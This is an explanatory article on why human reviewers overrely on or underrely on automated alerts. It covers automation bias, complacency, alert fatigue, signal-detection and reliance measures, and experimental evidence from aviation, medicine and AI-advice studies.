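# Overreliance on Machine-Generated Alerts by Human Reviewers

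## What does it mean to rely too much on an alert?

A reviewer relies too much on automated alerts when they accept a machine's flag even though the available evidence suggests otherwise, or when they take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people use machines, developed the current terms for this problem in the 1990s, largely from work on aviation. Researchers have since found the same problem in hospitals and in much office work.

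Reviewing alerts works in much the same way across fields. A machine screens more items than any staff could read, such as drug orders, X-rays, logins, card payments or passages of text, and flags a small share of them. Each flag is an *alert*, a signal that the item may need action, and it goes to a person who confirms or dismisses it. Confirming an alert can lead a pharmacist to hold back a patient's drug, a bank to block a customer's payment, or a security analyst to lock out an employee. Dismissing it usually closes the matter. In many of these jobs, the reviewer sees only the flagged items, and the rest go through without human review.

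Institutions have a person review alerts to catch the machine's mistakes. The reviewer can do this only to the extent that their decision draws on something besides the alert, such as the patient's chart or the customer's payment history.

### One queue in numbers

Suppose a machine screens 100,000 items in a week and 500 of them are real problems. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of screened items that are real problems, here 0.5%. The machine flags 90% of the real problems, so its *sensitivity* is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 99,500 harmless items, and those alerts are *false alarms*.

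| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| No alert | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The *precision* of the alerts is the share that point to real problems, here 450 out of 5,425, or 8.3%. Medical researchers call this positive predictive value. The reviewer sees about eleven false alerts for every true one, which may seem like a lot for a machine with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate.

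Before screening, the odds that an item is a real problem are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199. An alert is 18 times as likely on a real problem as on a harmless item (0.90 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18. The new odds are 18 to 199, which is still a probability of only about 8%. The absence of an alert is also informative, because it lowers the probability of a real problem from one in 200 to about one in 1,900 (50 of the 94,575 unflagged items).

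Precision depends on the number of real problems in the queue as well as on the machine. If the queue held 5,000 real problems instead of 500, the same machine's precision would rise to 49%.

### Where the reviewer can go wrong

The reviewer can also err by acting on some of the 4,975 false alarms. If she confirms only one in ten of them, she acts against about 500 harmless items, more than the 450 real problems the machine found. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong alert although other available evidence contradicts it. If nothing in the record could have exposed the false alarm, the reviewer still made a mistake, but it is hard to blame it on her trust in the machine.

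An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which can happen with any of the 50 unflagged problems. If reviewers never see unflagged items, they cannot find those 50, and the fault lies with whoever designed the queue. Even reviewers who do see them might have missed some without the machine, so calling a miss an omission error in the strict sense requires knowing how often people miss the same problem unaided. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review, found that few studies reported a statistical test against a control condition.

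The reviewer can also dismiss true alerts. If she dismisses one in five, she lets 90 real problems through, nearly twice as many as the machine missed, and the share of problems caught falls from 90% to 72%. When her queue contains only alerts, her work can raise precision but not sensitivity, because she never sees the problems the machine missed.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, participants using drug prescribing software missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, which is why hospitals still want the software.

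In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the common cause of these errors *automation bias*, the use of a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and weighing of evidence. Their work grew out of research on automated aids for pilots. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition from Mosier's group, in which automated cues become a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, omission and commission errors come from the same habit, and which one occurs depends on whether the machine missed a problem or flagged one that wasn't there.

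### When following the machine is the right choice

A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine does not necessarily rely on it too much. Suppose the flagged items in the queue are card payments, of which 4,975 are genuine and 450 are fraudulent. Blocking a genuine purchase costs the bank $10 in lost business, and letting a fraud through costs $200. The bank loses $49,750 if it blocks every flagged payment without review, and $90,000 if it ignores every alert. If it has no other information, it should block them all, even though about eleven in twelve are genuine. At this ratio of false to true alerts, the two policies cost the same when a missed problem costs about eleven times as much as a needless action.

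Whether reviewers should check alerts depends partly on *verification cost*, the time and effort it takes to find out whether an alert is right. If each check costs $5 and always gives the right answer, the bank spends $27,125 checking all 5,425 alerts, which is cheaper than blocking them all. At $15 a check, the total is $81,375, and blocking them all is cheaper. Confirming every alert without checking can therefore be sensible at one bank and a mistake at another, even though the reviewers' decisions would look identical in the log.

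The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Leaving errors uncorrected because of the extra effort might be a reasonable way to save effort or might be overreliance, depending on how serious the errors are. The effect of attitude is harder to justify, since liking AI does not make a given suggestion more accurate.

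The same reasoning applies to the unflagged items. At $5 a look, the bank would spend $472,875 reading all of them to catch 50 frauds worth $10,000 in total, so it is right not to read them. If each missed problem cost $20,000, reading them all would be worth the money. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. How much checking is warranted also depends on the cost of each check and each missed problem, so a reviewer who checks nothing is complacent only if some checking would have been worth the cost.

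*Overreliance* is following the machine when one should not, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when one should follow it. The distinction comes from an influential 1997 paper in which Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". In this literature, "misuse" does not imply bad intent. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from the observation that people often both misuse and disuse automation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the same terms to language models, instead of people, auditing computer code with the help of a scanning tool. It also repeats a point from the earlier research on people, that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse.

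### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

A reviewer can trust a machine's alerts but distrust its silence, or the reverse, so a single scale from too little trust to too much is incomplete. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, raised this possibility in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). The second paper uses a simplified example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. *Compliance* is acting as if there is a problem when the machine gives an alert, as when the light comes on and the pilot treats the carburettor as iced. *Reliance on silence* is acting as if there is no problem when the machine gives no alert, so the pilot does nothing about ice while the light is off. Alarm researchers call this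 "reliance", which can be confused with the everyday word.

In Meyer's analysis, a rational user's compliance with alerts should depend only on precision, and reliance on silence should depend only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged items that are harmless. More trustworthy alerts are therefore no reason to rely more on silence, and vice versa. In the queue, halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% nearly doubles precision, from 8.3% to 15.3%, but the chance that an unflagged item is a real problem hardly changes, going from one in 1,892 to about one in 1,940. If engineers instead raise sensitivity from 90% to 98%, precision barely changes, at 9.0%, while the risk in an unflagged item drops to a fifth of what it was.

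In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether people keep reliance and compliance separate. They showed sixty students blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether each grid contained a 3. Half did. In most trials, a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" appeared first. The researchers measured how far each colour shifted a student's readiness to answer "threat", compared with blocks of trials that had no cues.

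Students complied with the red cues as the analysis prescribes, since whether the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time made no detectable difference to how they treated the red ones. Their reliance on the green cues, which meant the machine had nothing to report, departed from the analysis. When the red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave the green cues no weight, although green was right 90% of the time. Only the group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on green. False alarms can therefore also make people distrust a machine when it reports nothing.

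The comparison had only thirty students, so I would not rely on its null result for compliance, but the asymmetry agrees with earlier experiments that the paper cites.

The reason is unsettled. The proposal that people notice false alarms more easily than misses fits poorly here, because both cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence at the first sign of any fault.

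The students also trusted the machine too little overall. The groups with the better cues scored 2.05 and 2.39 in their two aided blocks on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets. They would have scored 3.03 by copying the cue every time. This is clear underreliance, and it occurred even though the students had help, feedback and a cash incentive.

### Automation bias, complacency and alert fatigue

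*Automation bias*, *complacency* and *alert fatigue* are different problems, though writers on the subject often use the terms interchangeably. A pharmacist who lets a tenfold overdose through could be showing any of them. If the software raised no alert and she took that as clearance, despite having the dose and the patient's weight on the screen, she shows automation bias, and the result is an omission error. If she no longer opens unflagged orders at all, though the software misses enough bad orders to justify spot checks, she shows complacency. If the software did flag the order, but it was the fortieth alert of the morning and she dismissed it like the others, she shows alert fatigue, which is a fall in the attention a reviewer gives to each alert as alerts multiply or repeat.

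A pharmacist who clicks alerts away and one who has stopped opening orders can let the same overdose reach a patient, but the remedies differ. Fewer alerts would help only the first. Alert fatigue tends to cause underreliance, because tired reviewers ignore correct alerts. It can also cause overreliance when confirming an alert is the quickest way to clear the screen.

Automation bias and complacency are harder to tell apart. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias as accepting a system's guidance and ceasing to look for confirming evidence, an effect reportedly strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal. It links complacency to circumstances, with people least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. But circumstances don't clearly separate the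 two. Human factors researchers had long associated automation bias with multitasking as well, and Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnoses that were hard to verify. It is safer to distinguish them by behaviour, based on whether the person failed to look, or looked and let the machine's output replace their own judgement.

Of these terms, automation bias is the one that has been written into law. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028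 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

### High volume and weak feedback

Meyer's pilot watches one light and soon learns whether the ice was real, because the engine falters if it was. Reviewers working through a queue have many alerts to judge and don't soon learn whether each one was correct. Two full-time reviewers have 80 hours a week between them for 5,425 alerts, or about 53 seconds per alert, including the time to open the record. They don't have time for a five-minute check on most alerts, however useful it would be, so they must choose which alerts to check and decide the rest on little evidence.

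Reviewers also get little chance to learn which alerts deserved a check. *Weak feedback* means that they find out whether they were right late, rarely, only for some decisions, or never. Confirming an alert often leads to an investigation, whose result may come back to the reviewer, but dismissing one usually leads to nothing. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 alerts a day, about eight of them real, and dismisses every false alarm along with one in five of the real problems. She is right about 98 times out of 100, so her method seems to her to work. Someone else discovers her one or two daily mistakes weeks later, if anyone does. In the digit experiment, by contrast, half the grids held a target, and the students saw the right answer after every trial.

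Institutions can intervene at both points. *Cognitive forcing* makes a person think before accepting advice, for example by having them record a judgement before the alert appears. At 53 seconds per alert, this leaves less time for checking. Supervisors can also measure a reviewer's performance by placing *seeded test items*, which have known answers, in the work queue. Seeded alerts can reveal commission errors and true alerts that the reviewer dismisses. To measure omission errors, supervisors must also show the reviewer unflagged items, which a queue built only from alerts cannot include.

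## How can overreliance be measured?

Most review software logs which alerts a reviewer confirmed and which she dismissed. A manager can use the log to calculate how often she agreed with the machine and, if someone later establishes the right answers, how often she was right, but neither figure shows whether she relies on the machine too much.

### Agreement and accuracy

At a precision of 8.3%, 1,000 alerts from the queue in the previous section would include 83 that point to real problems and 917 false alarms. The table compares four reviewers.

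| Reviewer | Real problems confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Agreement with machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 83 | 917 | 100% | 8.3% |
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 91.7% |
| Confirms 120 alerts | 60 | 60 | 12% | 91.7% |
| Makes no mistakes | 83 | 0 | 8.3% | 100% |

Suppose 83 of 1,000 alerts point to real problems. A reviewer who dismisses every alert is right 91.7% of the time but catches none of the problems. Another reviewer confirms 120 alerts, catching 60 real problems but missing 23 and acting on 60 false alarms. She also makes 83 mistakes, so her accuracy is the same. Accuracy gives missed problems and needless actions equal weight, and when real problems are rare, it mostly reflects how a reviewer handles the harmless items.

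The rate at which reviewers agree with alerts is also a poor measure of overreliance. In a queue of 1,000 alerts, 83 of them real, a flawless reviewer would agree with 8.3%, but so would someone who confirmed 83 alerts at random, of which only about seven would be real. Near-total agreement would be alarming in this queue, but a careful reviewer would also agree with nearly every alert if 95% of them were real.

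Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on when people should follow AI advice. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported agreement, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice. None of these measures shows whether people followed the AI in the right cases. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, urge researchers to distinguish reliance behaviour from the quality of decisions.

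A high response rate can be harmless. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had sixty students operate a simulated mining drill while a tone signaled when a cart in a hidden window was full. One version of the alarm caught 91% of full carts and sounded falsely 15% of the time, and another caught 67% and sounded falsely 3% of the time. Students responded to about 97% of the tones with either version. But responding only meant opening the window to look, which took little effort, so it was sensible. If a log doesn't separate checking an alert from acting on it, these students would appear to have followed the alarm blindly.

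Asking people how much they rely on a machine is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of their reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the machine's advice.

### Separating skill from caution

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, gives a better description of the reviewer who confirms 120 alerts. It starts from two rates. Her *hit rate*, H, is the share of real problems she confirms, 60 out of 83, or 72%. Her *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of false alarms she confirms, 60 out of 917, or 6.5%. (This is separate from the machine's own false-alarm rate.)

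Signal detection theory assumes that each alert gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the problem is real. These amounts follow a bell curve for harmless items and another of the same width, but centred higher, for real problems. The reviewer confirms an alert when the evidence exceeds her threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for calculating her skill and her threshold from the rates at which she confirms alerts for real problems and for harmless items.

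Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.59 − (−1.51) = 2.10

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 72% becomes 0.59 and 6.5% becomes −1.51. Researchers call d′ the *sensitivity index*, and a value of 0 means the reviewer can't tell real problems from harmless items at all.

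The threshold, or *decision criterion*, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.59 − 1.51) = 0.46

At zero, the threshold lies midway between the two curves. Her positive value means that she demands more evidence than that before she confirms.

Whether 0.46 is too strict depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, defines overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best threshold can be calculated. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should confirm an alert whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless item, where

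β = (harmless items ÷ real problems) × (cost of a needless action ÷ cost of a miss)

For the bank in the previous section, β is (917 ÷ 83) × ($10 ÷ $200), or 0.55. The matching criterion is ln(β) ÷ d′, or −0.28, so the reviewer's criterion of 0.46 is much too strict. With the same skill and a criterion of −0.28, she would catch about 75 frauds and block about 203 genuine payments, and her mistakes would cost the bank roughly $3,540 instead of $5,200. She therefore relies on the alerts too little, even though half of those she confirms are false.

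Where real problems are few, d′ means little for a reviewer who confirms almost nothing or almost everything. The reviewer who dismisses everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total, which changes her hit rate to 0.6% and her false-alarm rate to 0.05%. Her d′ is then about 0.75, a respectable score, even though she never read an alert. The corrected rates differ only because her queue holds eleven times as many false alarms as real problems.

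*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used the two measures to find a bias that accuracy did not reveal. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others had a simulated assistant that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the three groups that received recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. A group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no clear shift in criterion.

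Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. However, people were very reluctant to make accusations at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. That shift would be harmful where false accusations do serious harm and helpful where misses do.

### Comparing people with and without the machine

A reviewer's hit rate and criterion describe her errors but don't show how many of them the machine caused. The most direct way to measure this is to give the same items to a control group without the machine. Suppose the machine fails to flag 50 real problems. If reviewers without the machine miss 15 of them and reviewers with it miss 25, the machine accounts for ten extra misses. The comparison can't show which ten, because reviewers would have missed some of the 25 even without the machine. Reviewers also need to be randomly assigned to the two groups, or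 the groups may differ in skill.

Accurate systems make too few mistakes to measure overreliance in a short experiment, so researchers often deliberately include wrong advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used software that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. Sixteen random reviews would have included about two pieces of wrong advice, so the researchers chose 16 for which half the advice was wrong. This gave them eight chances per person to observe overreliance.

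Planting errors makes a study less realistic. People who receive wrong advice half the time may grow more suspicious than people who receive it one time in seven, even though Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback after two practice reviews. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing two versions of a screen than for estimating how often reviewers at work follow wrong alerts. Researchers must also leave enough evidence in each case to expose the planted error, or they will be measuring bad luck rather than overreliance.

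### Judgements before and after advice

A control group reveals the machine's effect only on average. To see it in individual cases, researchers ask each person for a judgement, show the advice, and let the person revise. Suppose a reviewer and the machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases:

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Follows the machine | Keeps her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 12 (overreliance) | 28 |
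| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 | 15 (underreliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues compute two measures from such a table. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps a right answer when the advice is wrong, here 28 out of 40 cases, or 70%. The other 30% is overreliance. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she gives up a wrong answer when the advice is correct, here 45 out of 60 cases, or 75%. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

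The table leaves out every case in which her first judgement matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell in those cases whether she relied on the machine or simply held the same view. An older measure counts them anyway. If she and the machine had also made the same mistake in 20 further cases and she had kept her answer, the older measure would put her overreliance at 32 out of 60, or 53%, although the machine changed her mind for the worse only 12 times. Leaving those 20 cases out has a drawback too, because the measure then can't detect whether the machine's agreement stopped her from looking again. When there are more than two possible answers, as in that paper's task of telling colds, influenza and dengue apart, the person and the machine can also disagree and both be wrong, which neither measure covers.

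Each of the two measures is easy to misread alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 100 people who saw advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which the researchers took as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people's relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, meaning that they gave up their first answer for correct advice 29.6% of the time. They did so for wrong advice almost as often, 28.1% of the time, so they were barely telling the two apart. They mostly kept their first answer, and people who do that score well on self-reliance even if they can't spot errors.

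Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and found more discrimination, but not much. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and wrong advice in 20%. The paper treats these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which give a d′ of about 0.4. This follows *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which framed human oversight of AI as signal detection. For Berger and colleagues a "hit" means accepting correct advice, whereas for Benk and Miller it means finding a theme that is present. The two meanings coincide in a queue that contains only alerts, because accepting a correct alert also means catching a real problem.

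A combined score can hide the fact that one kind of reliance improved while another did not. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people correctly overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

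The before-and-after design also changes the behaviour it measures, because committing to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, and people may then defend that answer. Alert reviewers, by contrast, usually know that the machine has flagged an item before they open it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement and 20 recruited lay people, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests about professionals who see the alert first. Researchers can test whether making a first judgement changes behaviour by adding a group that sees the advice straight away.

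When people give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can use *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

One measure of reliance is how far a reviewer moves from her first estimate toward the machine's, as a fraction of the gap between them. If an analyst puts the chance of fraud at 20%, sees a machine score of 80% and settles on 50%, she has moved 30 of the 60 points, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure captures partial influence that a yes-or-no decision would hide. It is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. It also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If she and the machine are equally accurate and make unrelated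 errors, the best average weight is 0.5, but it is higher if the machine is much more accurate.

### Checking what the machine did not flag

A log of alerts doesn't show omission errors, so someone has to check unflagged items for real problems, preferably without knowing whether the machine flagged them. Because only about one unflagged item in 1,900 is a real problem, a small random sample will probably contain none, and experimenters usually plant some. They then compare how many of the planted problems reviewers miss with and without the machine.

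Besides counting misses, researchers can measure overreliance on an alarm's silence by counting how often people check without being prompted. Zuniga and colleagues did this with the hidden cart and found no significant difference in how often students checked between versions of the alarm, even though one missed 9% of full carts and another missed 33%. The students were not told when the alarm missed a full cart, so they had little reason to adjust.

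Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, measured people's decision thresholds, response times and confidence separately for trials with and without an alert. When alerts were less precise, people behaved differently on trials without an alert, which matches the earlier digit experiment. Their thresholds and response times changed but their confidence ratings did not, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change.

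### Following at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting overreliance case by case can lead to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than if they had always followed it, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the individual mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance.

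Guo and colleagues measure overreliance by comparing the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. When the reviewer's first judgement differs from the machine's advice, the ideal decision-maker picks whichever has the better expected payoff. The reviewer's *reliance level* is the share of these disagreements in which she sides with the machine. She overrelies if her level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and underrelies if it is lower.

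In the table above, each correct final answer in the 100 disagreements can be given one point. The reviewer sides with the machine 57 times (12 plus 45) and scores 73 points (28 plus 45). She would score 60 by always following the machine and 40 by always keeping her own judgement, so the best blanket policy, which Guo and colleagues call the *rational baseline*, scores 60. If each case file contains enough evidence to settle who is right, the ideal decision-maker sides with the machine 60 times and scores 100, the *rational benchmark*. Judging case by case could therefore add at most 40 points to the baseline.

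To separate the two sources of loss, Guo and colleagues add an ideal decision-maker who must side with the machine exactly as often as the reviewer does. With only 57 acceptances to use, it accepts 57 of the 60 correct pieces of advice, rejects all the wrong ones and scores 97. The loss then splits as follows:

- Reliance loss, from following the machine at the wrong rate, is (100 − 97) ÷ 40, or 7.5% of the gap.
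- Discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is (97 − 73) ÷ 40, or 60% of the gap.

The remaining 32.5% is her gain over the blanket policy. By this measure she underrelies slightly, even though she abandoned a correct answer 12 times. Persuading her to trust the machine a little more would add at most three points, while helping her recognize wrong advice could add 24.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that overreliance had cancelled out the benefit of the AI's explanations. Participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance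 and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from their judgements. Such a task gives people almost no chance to show that they can improve on the AI.

The method's weak point is its benchmark, the best achievable score, which is hard to estimate when every case is different. A perfect score is usually impossible because some wrong advice looks exactly like correct advice. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed an ideal decision-maker could have predicted the outcomes in the data, which sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

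### Why an override is not in itself an error

A hospital or bank that has no first judgements and few verified outcomes can still compute its *override rate*, the share of alerts that reviewers dismiss. In the queue of 1,000 alerts, a flawless reviewer has an override rate of 91.7%. The reviewer who confirms 120 alerts has a rate of 88%, and 857 of her 880 overrides are correct. Someone who dismissed 880 alerts at random would have the same rate but miss about 73 real problems, compared with her 23.

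*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. The alert may repeat an earlier one, arrive at the wrong moment or concern an exception that the staff already know about. An override can be right even when the alert is accurate. For example, software may correctly warn that two drugs interact when a doctor has prescribed them together on purpose and is monitoring the patient. An auditor who checks only whether the interaction exists would wrongly record the override as a mistake.

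Xie and colleagues recommend that managers also track the reasons for overrides, response times and patient outcomes. A stronger check is for an independent assessor to judge a sample of cases from the underlying record, without seeing the reviewer's decision. The sample should include confirmed alerts as well as overrides, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong alert leaves no override to audit.

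## How often do people follow wrong alerts or miss what was not flagged?

In published studies, people followed anywhere from about a quarter of wrong alerts to nearly all of them. Few of these studies had a comparison group working without the machine, so they seldom show how many of the errors it caused. One early laboratory experiment did have such a group, and it measured how often the same people followed wrong alerts and how often they missed what was not flagged.

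### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick wanted to know whether people miss unannounced events because they have an automated aid, or would have missed them anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, describes how 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds each. Throughout, they used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge's pointer entered a red zone. The eight flights contained 100 such events.

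Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It handled 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so Skitka rated it 94% reliable for each kind of failure. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right.

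The average numbers of correct responses, worked out from Skitka's figures, were:

| What the aid did | Events | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the aid accounts for nearly all of the first group's misses. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct answer was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

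The aid still improved the overall score, because it worked far more often than it failed. It added 11.18 correct responses on the 88 events it announced correctly. Its silences cost 2.26 and its wrong instructions 3.92, which left a net gain of about five. (The published totals add up only if the unaided students get full marks on the six wrong-instruction events, where they had no instruction to follow.)

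The size of that gain depends on how often the aid fails. Compared with having no aid, students gave about one more correct response for every eight events it announced correctly, and about one fewer for every two events on which it failed. The gain would therefore disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five, assuming that students treated a worse aid in the same way. The total also counts every event as equally important. If mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as other mistakes, the students would have been better off without it.

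On average, the students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at 81% when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events it didn't announce (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). These correlations come from about 40 people who answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

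The students also gained little from checking less. Skitka found no significant difference in steering between the groups, though the students with the aid should have steered better if they had used it to free up attention. Both groups found the experiment equally difficult.

Error rates were somewhat lower in a follow-up with 144 students, all of whom had the aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

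### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong instruction from the computer may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer anyway. Researchers can't tell which happened from button presses, so Skitka ran three studies on paper, where the text gave students both the computer's message and the gauge readings to make sure they saw both.

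In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how reliable the computer was (50%, 80% or 90%), how reliable the gauges were, and how far away the nearest airport was. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. Since the versions were balanced, a general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average.

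Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. The average score was 0.01, but individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. A score of +0.33 means following the computer in 12 of the 18 choices.

The other two stories were about a car that might have lost its oil pressure (69 students) and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students). In both, one source indicated that action was needed and the other showed nothing wrong. The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.04, but students tended to follow whichever source indicated a need for action. In the reactor story, they followed the computer in 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and they followed the gauges about as often when the gauges indicated that one was needed.

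Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they do not look for other evidence, rather than because they see it and discount it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The stories show that students can weigh two sources sensibly when they are given both and told how reliable each is, but not where the students in the simulator were looking.

The preference for action may explain some commission errors by itself, since following an alert nearly always means taking action. This preference can be reasonable, though Skitka treats it as a bias. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports that a reactor is overheating, and gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If the two err independently and the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, there is still a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. Shutting it down is the better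 choice if a missed overheating would do more than 2.25 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. The students leaned more strongly towards a shutdown when the story said that radiation could harm people nearby, which fits this reasoning.

### Pilots and clinicians

Students with little at stake might be careless. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of pilots trained on computerised cockpits, who flew scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. In one event, described by Aviation Today (2000), the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

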